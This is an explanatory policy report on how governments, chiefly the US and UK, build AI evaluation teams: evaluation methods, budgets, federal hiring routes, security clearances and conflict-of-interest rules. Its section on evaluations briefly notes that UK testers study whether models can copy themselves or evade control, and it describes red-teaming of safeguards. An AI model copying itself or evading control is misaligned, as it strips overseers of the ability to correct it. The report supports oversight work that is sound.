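# Building government technical expertise in AI: hiring, pay, training time and what a crisis could produce

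## What government AI evaluators do, and how many there are

Government technical expertise in AI is a state's ability to judge AI systems using its own staff, without relying on what developers choose to disclose. The need is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build these models and employ most of the people who know how to test them. To judge the models independently, a government needs evaluators who can design, run and interpret evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work.

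Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Commission's AI Office does this work for the European Union.

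### How an evaluation works

Evaluators start by choosing a threat to test for, because they can't judge how dangerous a model is without specifying the danger. The research areas that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described in June 2026 include help with cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards against misuse, and a model's ability to copy itself or evade control. Each requires different tests and specialists. In its cyber evaluation *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute compared closed models, which run only on their developers' terms, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unsupervised.

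Evaluators next build tasks that turn a worry into something a model can pass or fail. For cyber, a task might be a mock network with a planted flaw and an automatic check on whether the model got through. Building the tests costs more than running them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that costed the American center's duties in 2026, estimated $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, against $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the tests. IFP expects a finished set of tests to last many years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic, because a task can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one once every new model solves it, and new models arrive quickly. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords worried about the breakup of UK AISI's parent department, said in 2026 that twelve months equals three generations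 of frontier models, as Computer Weekly reported.

Evaluators also need access to the models. They can download an open-weight model and run it if they have enough computing power, but testing a closed model requires the developer's cooperation, especially before release. UK AISI has pre-release access to leading models. The US center works through voluntary agreements, and no law requires American developers to act on its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

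The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Without knowing how well this was done, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Scores depend increasingly on scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and lets it work through many steps, and IFP notes that evaluators have to experiment to find the set-up that works best. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheaper tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model, and that estimates of cyber risk should always be read alongside the computing budget used to produce them, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

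According to IFP, evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it brute-forced a solution or failed because the question itself was faulty. Checking is harder with AI agents, models that carry out many steps without a person prompting each one. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent booking a flight. The final booking may be correct even though the agent made a huge mistake on the way, which an evaluator would find only by reading the full record of its steps.

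In the open-weight comparison, UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The estimate depends on how well the evaluators draw out each model's abilities. If they did this better for the closed models than for the open ones, they would overestimate the gap. If the estimate is right, safeguards on a closed model restrict access to a given level of hacking ability for roughly half a year, until an open model with no operator to refuse requests can do much the same.

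Officials need that kind of inference more than they need the score, so evaluators also have to explain it to them. On November 30, 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and asked UK AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute's staff had written that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them, but that they remained "highly uncertain" of this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham read both the warning and the qualification to Parliament. Officials have listened less to the American center. It seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the model went offline under US export controls in 2026, but Transformer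 found little sign that the results influenced the decision.

### Three kinds of expertise

Figures for "AI staff" in government often combine evaluators with engineers who build or buy AI systems for the state's own use and policy staff who write rules, negotiate and advise. The three groups overlap a little but cannot substitute for one another. An engineer who installs an assistant for a tax office makes sure it handles ordinary requests reliably, while an evaluator tests how it handles the worst requests from a skilled person trying hard to make it misbehave. Policy staff can use an evaluator's findings, but most could not tell whether a score of zero means that the model is safe or that the test was poor.

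A government can therefore hire many technical staff of one kind without gaining any of another. In its estimates for 2026–27, DSIT, then the UK's science and technology department, reported an increase of £117.2 million for the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's digital infrastructure. That increase is nearly twice what the department planned to spend on UK AISI in the same year, and it could pay for hundreds of engineers without adding anyone who can test a frontier model.

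Official categories make the confusion worse, because a count by job code can group AI evaluators with the people who run an agency's email. In July 2026 the center, still calling itself CAISI, advertised for a member of its Frontier Assessment team to evaluate US and foreign models, build the software for experiments and brief officials. The post carries the federal job code 2210, which covers information technology work of all kinds, and applicants had to show "IT-related" experience in areas such as customer service and attention to detail.

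Budgets also combine AI testing with other work. The Prime Minister's Office cites "another £500 million" in the 2026 Budget for testing frontier AI, but that sum also covers cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AI security specialists also differ in their skills. LawAI, a legal research institute, divides them into eight types in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, its study of emergency hiring. One type does model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), while others work on hardware, data forensics and application security.

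### Staff and budgets

UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in June 2026. This figure is clearer than most because the institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. However, it includes people who build tools or research ways to make models safer, as well as evaluators.

DSIT (2025) set the institute's budget at £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to maintain current operations. The institute still gave its budget as £66 million in mid-2026. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the October 2026 Budget added £120 million. This would raise the planned budget by half if spread over four years, or double it if spread over two.

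An unconfirmed count from late 2025 put CAISI's staff at slightly over 20. Transformer's July 2026 comparison, that UK AISI has more than three times as many people, is consistent with that count but also with a larger one. The budget is a better check. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs the center about $350,000 a year, with about $195,000 in salary and the rest in overheads. At that rate, a $10 million budget pays for at most 28 people, with nothing left for computing or contracts.

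Congress appropriated $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Other accounts give $15 million for 2026, the total the center had available, because they include half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The center spread the loan evenly over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

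The same difference explains why two comparisons with Britain seem to conflict. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding of the American center, while the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Almost six times $15 million and about eight times $10 million both give a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. A figure of $55 million also circulates for the American center, but it covers all AI research and measurement at NIST, the standards agency that houses the center. The center's $10 million is part of that total, according to a letter to Congress from the advocacy group ARI (2026).

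Proposals for more money vary widely in size. The "Staff, at most" column below shows the most staff each sum could fund, calculated by dividing it by IFP's figure of $350,000 per person.

| Annual sum | What it is | Staff, at most | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | 28 | FedScoop |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 42 | IFP |
| $20 million | Bill H.R. 9363, approved in a House committee in June 2026 | 57 | FedScoop |
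| $26 million | Estimate for a center with basic evaluations only | 74 | IFP |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 77 | IFP |
| $84 million | Estimate for a center able to carry out all its assigned tasks | 240 | IFP |
| $100 million | Figure favored by Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | 285 | FedScoop |

Accounts differ on why the bill was limited to $20 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what the center would need. Transformer's sources point to a House rule that bars a bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. IFP's cost estimate lends some support to the $100 million figure, but IFP is campaigning for a larger center. The estimate uses a flat rate per person, which understates the cost of senior specialists.

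The EU AI Office cannot be included in this comparison because no dated count of its evaluators or separate budget for testing is available.

LawAI estimates that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers who work directly on alignment (making models behave as intended), safety and security. These researchers are the fair comparison for government evaluators, since the companies' total payrolls include sales staff and data-center engineers. A government does not need as many people, because checking a developer's claims takes fewer people than producing them. But one small government team has to cover several developers, and the American team has to cover foreign models too.

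### From a decision to a working evaluator

A government that decides to hire more evaluators waits through five stages before it has any:

1. Authorization and money. Someone has to approve the posts and fund them. In the United States these are separate acts: a bill such as H.R. 9363 can permit spending of $20 million a year, but Congress must still appropriate it.
2. Recruitment, from the advertisement to an accepted offer. For technical posts UK AISI asks for a CV and a short statement, then sets one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, as the AI Security Institute tells applicants.
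3. Vetting. The government checks the candidate's background and financial interests and, where the work involves classified information, decides on a security clearance.
4. Arrival. The new employee works out a notice period, perhaps moves city, and receives equipment and accounts.
5. Ramp-up, the time from the first day to independent, reliable work.

Some stages of hiring can overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the wait. A manager can write the job description and line up candidates while the money is still pending, but can't make a firm offer until it is approved. Vetting needs a named person, so it can hardly start before recruitment is nearly over, but it can run during that person's notice period. The order matters most for clearances. LawAI found that even the faster US hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and that clearance for the most sensitive material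 can take from six months to over a year. Done one after the other, those two stages take nine to eighteen months or more, which is two to four generations of models by Tarassenko's count.

Learning the job is the easiest stage to start earlier. If the employer lets recruits start before vetting ends, they can test open-weight models and work on unclassified tasks without a clearance. UK AISI also publishes Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so recruits can practice with it before their first day.

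## From vacancy to first day: how long recruitment takes

The US government took an average of 101 days to fill a post in fiscal 2024, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026). The office, which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, aims to cut the average to 80 days in fiscal 2026 and keep it there in 2027.

OPM does not state in its goals which two dates it counts between, and the choice could change the total by more than the 21 days it hopes to save. A count from the advertisement to the accepted offer would leave out the earlier approval of the vacancy and the later background check. OPM also runs a public dashboard that tracks agencies against an "end to end hiring roadmap", which suggests a longer count. The dashboard covers what the government calls mission-critical occupations, a much wider group than AI specialists, so the official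 figures are only a rough guide to how long it takes to hire an evaluator.

### The ordinary route

Most federal civilian employees belong to the competitive service, where agencies must advertise posts and compare applicants on merit. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) sets out the steps. Since October 2025, a hiring committee in each agency has had to approve every vacancy first. Staff then prepare a job analysis, which lists the job's duties and required skills. They can reuse an old analysis for a familiar job, but an evaluator's post is new to most agencies and its duties change with each generation of models.

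The agency then advertises the job on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website. Since May 2025, job ads for all but the most junior grades have had to include four essay questions, one of which asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders. Federal workers have challenged the questions in court as a "loyalty test" that discourages people from applying, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*.

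Once applications close, human resources staff check who is legally eligible, then who is qualified, and rank those who remain. Many offices used to base the ranking on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills, often from one to five. In May 2025, OPM told agencies to stop ranking people this way and to use at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire. The hiring manager then receives the names of the best candidates, interviews some of them and makes an offer. Agencies decide how many people to interview and how many times, so interviewing can take much longer at some agencies than at others.

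After a candidate accepts, the agency must still run a background check, issue a badge and computer, and open accounts. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025, republished by LawAI) estimates that building access and IT setup take a few weeks. OPM's goals do not divide the 101 days among these steps. Figures from a recent hiring program suggest that much of the delay comes after a manager chooses someone.

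### Faster routes and their limits

Direct-hire authority lets an agency appoint a qualified applicant without rating and ranking the others. OPM grants it where candidates are scarce or the need is critical. After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, OPM allowed direct hire for AI positions in six occupations, including computer scientist, data scientist and information technology specialist (job code 2210). The American testing center's July 2026 advertisement for its Frontier Assessment team lists code 2210, so an evaluator's post can fall within one of these six occupations.

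Direct-hire authority removes only part of the process. An agency still has to advertise on USAJOBS and give priority to certain federal employees who lost their jobs in workforce reductions, which probably takes more work after the cuts of 2025. One expert told the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that direct hire can, in rare cases, take only several days. That estimate excludes security clearance and the other checks that come before the first day.

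Schedule A is a group of exceptions for posts where competitive examination is impractical. Its time limits vary:

- For a critical hiring need, an agency can appoint someone for 30 days and extend the appointment once, up to a limit of 60 days in any 12 months.
- University faculty with special qualifications can serve for up to 130 working days a year.
- Scientific and technical experts can advise an agency from time to time, with no end date if they work less than half-time.

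A 60-day appointment would give an experienced evaluator time to examine one model in an emergency, but it is too short for someone who has to learn the job first. OPM can add exceptions to Schedule A without asking Congress, so it could write one for AI emergencies that allows longer appointments.

Agencies can also appoint outside experts and consultants under a separate law. They can come from anywhere, including AI companies, and can serve indefinitely if they work only when the agency needs them. However, they cannot do the work of regular employees or fill in when the agency is short of staff. This makes the authority awkward for the American center, whose regular employees already evaluate models. It would better suit an agency with no evaluators, though such an agency would have nobody able to check the consultant's work. Agencies have used the authority sparingly. The Federal Trade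 Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal 2021, according to its inspector general.

Shared certificates save work at the start of recruitment. Under a 2016 law, one agency can advertise a type of job, process the applications and do some of the vetting, then send the resulting list of candidates to other agencies, which can choose from it without advertising again. Each agency still has to make its own offers and onboard its recruits.

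The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy concludes that even expedited routes "routinely" take three to six months. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on federal management. The Partnership estimates that when agencies borrow staff from universities and other nonprofits, the process takes three to six months on average from the first paperwork to the start date, and sometimes a year. Borrowing staff requires a signed agreement with the lender, which direct hire and most Schedule A appointments don't need. The Partnership has suggested that Schedule A takes about as long, but the institute's own comparison of the routes gives "weeks or months". The institute also thinks a critical-need appointment might take only days or a couple of weeks in a crisis.

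The expedited routes look hardly faster than ordinary hiring, at three to six months against an average of 101 days, probably because the two figures measure different things. The government-wide average includes familiar jobs that agencies fill all the time, while the estimate for borrowed staff includes negotiations between two employers. For planning, three months is a reasonable guess for an expedited hire who needs no clearance, though a few weeks is possible if the agency has already found the person and prepared the paperwork.

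### The Tech Force, from launch to first day

Officials have reported numbers for the US Tech Force at several stages of recruitment, which helps show which stages take time. The Trump administration launched the program in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists, mostly early-career, in federal agencies for two years. OPM screened applicants centrally and sent their names to agencies on shared certificates.

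FedScoop reported that by mid-April 2026, agencies could choose from just over 700 people on three hiring certificates. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said some offers had gone out, but he was not certain anyone had started. The Treasury's chief information officer wrote that he had "already recruited over 100 people", which could mean they had received offers or had started work.

In late May, the program's director, Kevin Hennecken, said about 200 people had been hired and about 10 were at work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. He expected the number at work to pass 100 in June and hoped for 300 to 500 by the end of the summer. The June number was about 60. By mid-November it was about 500, half the original goal, as Kupor said in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

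| Date | Stage reached | At work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Launch, with a goal of about 1,000 | 0 |
| Mid-April 2026 | Just over 700 candidates on three certificates | None confirmed |
| Late May 2026 | About 200 hired | About 10 |
| June 2026 | Agencies bringing in recruits | About 60 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Half the goal reached | About 500 |

OPM took about four months to recruit and screen the first 700 candidates. Seven months later, the program had about 500 people at work, some of whom may have come from later certificates. Central screening therefore helped with the steps it covered, but the delay then occurred at the agencies. In late May, the Department of Housing and Urban Development was just starting background checks on the people it had chosen, after first overhauling its own hiring process. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in June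 that bringing recruits in was slow even when Tech Force supplied the candidates. Some recruits may also have chosen to wait, since young people often finish a degree or work out a notice period before starting.

Pete Waterman, who directs the government's security approval program for cloud services, gave another reason in a post in August. He wrote that veterans' preference, the legal advantage veterans have in federal hiring, had made it difficult to hire for the program. His agency temporarily placed him on leave after the post. A shared certificate does not remove the rules he complained about, which govern how candidates are chosen.

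Between June and mid-November, the number of people at work grew by almost 90 a month. If that pace continues, the program will reach 1,000 around May 2027, about 17 months after launch. OPM says it will meet the goal and plans more hiring drives for particular departments, like the one it started with NASA in March 2026. A House draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would test the program in the Department of War, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*.

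Few of these recruits are likely to be evaluators. The first two certificates listed 353 candidates for software engineering and 201 for data science, and the third, with 163 names, included product managers. The Department of Housing and Urban Development wants its recruits for modernization projects. Cybersecurity specialists, for whom OPM announced a separate certificate in April, have skills closer to what a testing team needs. The program also borrows a few managers from technology companies. The program shows how quickly the government can bring in technical generalists when the White House wants them, and a team hiring rarer specialists should expect to take at least as long.

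### The 2023–24 talent surge

The Biden administration's October 2023 executive order began a "National AI Talent Surge". Agencies hired more than 150 people for AI and "AI-enabling" roles in the following five months, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). They planned to hire more than 500 others by the end of fiscal 2025 and reported that they needed over 350 more at the time.

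At about the same age, Tech Force had hired a similar number of people, some 200, but only about 10 of them had started work. The Biden administration did not say how many of its hires had started, only that more than 15 agencies had brought in at least one. If its count included people who had accepted offers but not yet started, the surge had added far fewer than 150 workers by then. Its job categories were also broad, with AI-enabling roles including lawyers, economists, product managers and technical recruiters.

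Within two weeks of the order, two fellowship programs had received more than 2,500 applications for such jobs. The US Digital Service, a White House technology unit, drew 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with relevant expertise, and hired 23 technologists. A general lack of interest in government work is therefore unlikely to explain the slow growth, although these numbers don't measure how many applicants could have tested a frontier model.

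Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies government use of AI, praised OPM for authorizing direct hire but warned, in comments published by Stanford Law School, that the surge could become a "talent blip". OPM was more than a year and a half late in forecasting how many AI workers agencies would need and in creating a job category for them. Without that forecast and job category, an agency can hire one person quickly but have no plan for hiring the next.

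### Is procedure the main obstacle?

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) puts burdensome procedure first among the barriers to hiring AI talent, ahead of low pay and low-prestige jobs. Tech Force's experience supports this view. The program had political backing, a list of screened candidates and agencies that wanted to hire them, yet almost nobody had started work after five months.

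The talent surge, however, is weak evidence that ranking applicants was not the main obstacle. Agencies could skip ranking by using direct hire for many AI posts, but they did so in only about 30 percent of their AI and AI-enabling advertisements. The authority was new, and some of the jobs may not have qualified. Still, the low share suggests that changing the rules does little if human resources staff don't know how to use the new ones or have no posts to fill.

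A hiring freeze can delay an appointment far longer than the hiring process itself. President Trump stopped most federal civilian hiring on January 20, 2025, and extended the freeze twice, to October 15. A manager with a vacancy in January could have waited 268 days before starting a process that takes 101 days on average. The freeze exempted national security and public safety jobs, but a testing post in the Commerce Department does not obviously qualify as either. In February 2025 Trump also ordered a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left, so an agency could build a new team only by shrinking its other teams faster.

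By late May 2026, the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since Trump took office, according to FedScoop. Tech Force was meant to make up for these losses, but its 500 recruits at work in November equal about 3 percent of that number.

Recruiters' limited knowledge of AI affects who gets hired as well as how fast. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that hiring managers may lack the knowledge to judge AI security specialists quickly, and that federal hiring teams are often short of staff even in normal times. Some excellent AI researchers have no advanced degree, so recruiters can't rely on credentials instead. OPM estimates that only about 20 percent of positions used competency-based assessments in fiscal 2024. Its targets are 75 percent in 2026 and 100 percent in 2027, but someone who understands the work has to design and mark a useful test.

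In April 2026 Kupor announced that OPM would replace the degree and minimum-experience requirements for the 2210 job code with a formal assessment. Three months later, the American center's advertisement under that code still asked for general IT experience. A strong machine-learning researcher might struggle to show that they meet this requirement, even though someone who has never tested a model could meet it.

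UK AISI's skills assessments and interviews take time that staff could spend testing models, but they let the institute see whether an applicant can do the work. No comparable day counts are available for UK AISI or the EU AI Office, so it is unclear whether either hires faster than an American agency.

Agencies need funding for a post before they can fill it. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that agencies lack both the funding for technical hiring and human resources offices with the capacity to do it. In 2024, the Biden administration's task force made funding its first recommendation. The president's budget that year requested $8 million for AI staff on digital service teams at eleven agencies. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per employee, that would pay for about two people at each agency.

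For the American testing center, the budget is probably a tighter limit than the hiring process. If the unconfirmed staff count from late 2025 is right, the center's fiscal 2026 appropriation could pay for fewer than eight more people, or about 20 more with its share of the Technology Modernization Fund loan, and that assumes it spent nothing on computing. Meeting OPM's 80-day target would have brought in those recruits three weeks sooner, but the center still couldn't have afforded more of them.

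## Security vetting, citizenship and conflicts of interest

A security clearance can take longer than the rest of the hiring process. The US government takes 101 days on average to fill a post, while recent government-wide figures for a Top Secret clearance range from 148 to 205 days. Whether an evaluator has to wait that long depends on what they will test.

### Which work needs a clearance

Much evaluation work, including many cyber tests of open-weight models, involves no state secrets. Testing a closed model before release exposes the evaluator to company secrets, but a confidentiality agreement can protect them.

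Evaluators need a security clearance when a test requires classified knowledge. To judge whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know the right answer, and US law protects much of nuclear weapon design as "Restricted Data". Some cyber tests also require secret information. For example, an intelligence agency may know how a hostile group breaks into power companies, but evaluators can test whether a model helps with those methods only if the agency can share them.

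According to UK AISI's *Careers* page, vetting requirements vary by role and some roles need none. American agencies have less to gain from dropping the clearance requirement, because federal staff without a clearance still undergo a background check. The most sensitive "public trust" posts involve no classified material, but the government's new vetting framework puts them in the same investigation tier as a Top Secret clearance, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog agency.

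### From application to decision

The US security clearance process has three stages. In initiation, the candidate fills in a long questionnaire, and the hiring agency checks it and sends it to an investigating body. In the investigation, that body checks the candidate's history. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations. In adjudication, officials read the findings and decide whether to trust the person with classified information. Most agencies adjudicate their own employees. Automated record checks then continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

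Mistakes in the paperwork delay vetting. Investigators returned 2.9 percent of applications between April and June 2026 for faults such as missing fingerprints, and each took an average of 12.5 days to correct. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee federal vetting.

### How long a clearance takes

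Published times differ so much because they measure different things. Some cover only the investigation, while others run from initiation to the recorded decision. Some cover only contractors. Until recently, most left out the slowest tenth of cases, a convention Congress established in 2004. The table shows average days in fiscal 2026, whose third quarter ran from April to June.

| Who | What the figure covers | Cases | Quarter | Top Secret level | Secret level |
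|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA's cases | Investigation only | Fastest 90% | Q3 | 67 | 49 |
| DCSA's cases | Investigation only | All | Q3 | 82 | 57 |
| Whole government | End to end | Fastest 90% | Q1 | 205 | 92 |
| Whole government | End to end | Fastest 90% | Q2 | 148 | 85 |
| Contractors | End to end | Fastest 90% | Q1 | 227 | 156 |
| Contractors | End to end | All | About Q3 | 243 | 197 |

The first four rows come from the council. In the rows for investigations, its two levels also include public trust posts. The contractor figures come from DCSA, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances.

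The 243 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance consist of 20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. Adjudication also takes longer than investigation for Secret clearances, at 117 days compared with 59. Hiring more investigators would therefore do little to shorten contractors' waits unless DCSA also sped up adjudication. The contractor total rose from 227 days to 243 over two quarters, but the earlier figure excluded the slowest tenth of cases, so the increase doesn't show that the process slowed.

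Across the whole government, a Top Secret clearance took an average of 220 days in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, including 168 for investigation and 40 for adjudication, according to Jones in *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers on the job board ClearedJobs.Net. DCSA's average investigation time for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret-level cases has since fallen from 157 days to 67 in three quarters.

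That should have shortened the whole process, and the drop from 205 days to 148 suggests it did. But 148 is exactly what the council had projected for that quarter in its previous report, and the Secret-level figure of 85 also matches its projection. The council may have predicted both averages to the day, or it may not yet have replaced the projections with real data. It projects 146 days for the third quarter, against a target of 75.

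An evaluator on the American center's own staff is a federal employee, so the whole-government figures fit best, though they omit the slowest cases. Five to eight months seems a reasonable planning estimate for a Top Secret clearance. An expedited hire adds three months, for a total of eight to eleven months if the two processes don't overlap. The wait could grow again, because DCSA's pending investigations rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 in the third quarter, which the council warns may slow cases.

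These averages don't include the time for the further decision an evaluator might need for access to "sensitive compartmented information", which includes much intelligence reporting. The agency that controls the material makes that decision, and Jones found no published figure for how long it takes.

### Errors in the official figures

GAO, the government's own auditor, checked 42 clearance timeliness figures from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found that 36 of them (86 percent) were wrong. A third of the 42 were off by 20 percent or more. The agencies were not a representative sample, so this error rate can't be generalized to the whole government. The main cause was widespread, however, because DCSA had miscalculated times covering 95 percent of clearances.

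DCSA should have ranked cases by total time, removed the slowest tenth and averaged each stage over the remaining cases. It also removed the slowest tenth within each stage, so each average came from a different group of people and was too low. For the General Services Administration, the reported average for initiation was 28 days instead of 36. The Department of War appeared to have met a goal for contractors that it had missed.

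The error ran from fiscal 2020 through 2024, and DCSA says it has corrected its method for data from fiscal 2025 onward. The figures for those years are therefore too low, which makes the recent improvement look smaller than it was. Czyz (2026), who directs GAO's work on the subject, told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114.

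GAO also found that measured vetting times left out as many as 15 days spent completing and correcting the questionnaire, because counting began only when the candidate submitted it. Officials planned to start including that time in fiscal 2026.

Some newer figures still conflict. The Performance Accountability Council put Top Secret-level investigations at 57 days in its report for the second quarter, then gave 90 days for the same quarter in its next report. A hiring manager who planned around the first figure would have underestimated the time by more than a month. That figure may describe only the final weeks, since the text says investigations had reached that speed "by the end of the quarter", but the table lists it alongside the averages for earlier quarters.

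### Who is eligible

Only citizens can get US security clearances, though foreigners with rare skills can receive limited authorizations. Ordinary competitive-service jobs are also generally closed to noncitizens, so even a team that handles no classified information may be unable to hire a foreign researcher directly.

Without a reliable count of citizenship among people who can test frontier models, any estimate of the share excluded by the citizenship requirement for security clearances would be a guess. Counts of AI researchers often record where people studied, which is a poor guide to citizenship. Treating everyone with a foreign first degree as ineligible would overstate the share excluded, because some of them have since become US citizens. Counting only people on temporary visas would understate it, because permanent residents can't normally get a clearance either.

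Britain's rules suggest that its officials think the loss would be large. UK AISI holds non-technical staff to the civil service's nationality rules, but for technical roles, which seem to be the hardest to fill, it can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsors their visas.

The usual obstacle in British vetting is too little time spent living in the UK. The Counter Terrorism Check, the lowest of the three levels that UK AISI lists, usually requires at least two years of recent UK residency. So does Security Clearance (SC), which allows regular access to secret material. Developed Vetting, for people who often handle top secret material, usually requires ten years or more. A researcher who moves from Toronto to London could immediately start work that doesn't need vetting and qualify for SC two years later, but would be unlikely to get Developed Vetting before the late 2030s. British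 citizens returning from several years at a Californian AI company could face the same problem.

Rules on drug use also deter some applicants, though past use is not an automatic bar. US law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. For earlier use, adjudicators consider how recent and frequent it was and whether the person is likely to do it again. Applicants from states that allow cannabis may not realize that recreational use can still break federal law. Lying about drug use on the questionnaire is a separate offense and may hurt an application more than the drug use itself.

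### Ways to shorten the wait

Agencies can let most recruits start before vetting is complete. Officials run quick checks, such as fingerprints, and make a "preliminary determination" that the person can begin work while the full investigation continues. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, this determination took an average of 24 days for the higher-risk level and 11 days for the level below. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, about 80 percent of workers don't have to wait for a final decision. That estimate is rough because only about half of agencies had submitted data, and they don't all measure the same way.

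If the figures are roughly right, an evaluator could start unclassified work about four months sooner. A preliminary determination doesn't by itself give access to classified information, so it helps most on teams that have unclassified work to do.

An interim clearance, officially called "temporary eligibility", gives some access. For contractors, Jones reports, it lasts up to a year, is limited to US citizens and requires that nothing adverse has come up. The government can withdraw it without appeal. It doesn't cover Restricted Data unless the person already has a final Secret clearance, which is its main weakness for AI testing. A contractor without a final Secret clearance could use an interim one to read an ordinary secret report on hackers, but not to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapon design. The government publishes no average time for granting interim clearances.

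Hiring someone who already has a clearance should be faster still. Under reciprocity, an agency accepts another agency's decision instead of investigating again. The council reports that this takes two days on average, but only for moves within the Department of War. The American testing center is in the Commerce Department, and there is no reliable figure for moves between departments. GAO reported in January 2024 that the Director of National Intelligence's office could not tell how often agencies honored each other's clearances. In a survey that year, 22 of 31 agencies said their biggest obstacle to honoring them was poor or incomplete data in IT systems, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

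Reciprocity also doesn't create new cleared evaluators. The people agencies can hire quickly through it already work in or around national security, and few of them are likely to have tested a frontier model. It may be more useful for bringing in weapons specialists to work alongside evaluators than for hiring the evaluators themselves.

Splitting the work saves the most time. An unclassified team can build the testing software, work on elicitation and run most of the tests, while a few cleared colleagues handle the questions that involve secrets. Only those colleagues then have to wait five to eight months for clearance. In Britain, the unclassified team can also include foreigners.

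This arrangement can make testing less thorough. If the cleared team finds that a model can provide dangerous information about weapons, it may be unable to tell the people best at drawing out the model's abilities which answer was alarming. Those people then can't check whether a better set-up would have produced more. Having a few people on both teams can reduce the problem, and an agency should start their clearances first.

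### Company shares and the law

Someone who passes vetting may still be unable to do the job because of what they own. AI companies pay employees partly in shares, and section 208 of the federal criminal code bars government employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in the test of that developer's next model, since a bad result could delay the release and lower the share price. The ban also covers matters that affect an outside employer.

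Regulations exempt small holdings in publicly traded companies. Anyone with more has to sell the shares or stay out of matters that affect the company (recusal). Selling can trigger a large tax bill, but the government can issue a "certificate of divestiture" that lets an employee postpone the tax by reinvesting in government bonds or diversified funds. Shares in a private company are harder to sell, because there may be few buyers and the company can restrict sales.

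Recusal works badly on a small testing team. An evaluator who used to work at OpenAI and kept their shares couldn't test OpenAI's models. Testing a rival's model could also be a conflict of interest, because a finding that keeps it off the market might raise OpenAI's value. Because there are only a few frontier developers, one shareholding could exclude an evaluator from much of the team's work.

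Similar limits apply when people leave. Officials must recuse themselves from matters affecting a company while negotiating for a job there, and senior officials face "cooling-off" periods after they leave government, according to *Revolving Doors*, a chapter of an Open Casebook law textbook. While discussing jobs with two developers, an evaluator may be unable to test either one's models.

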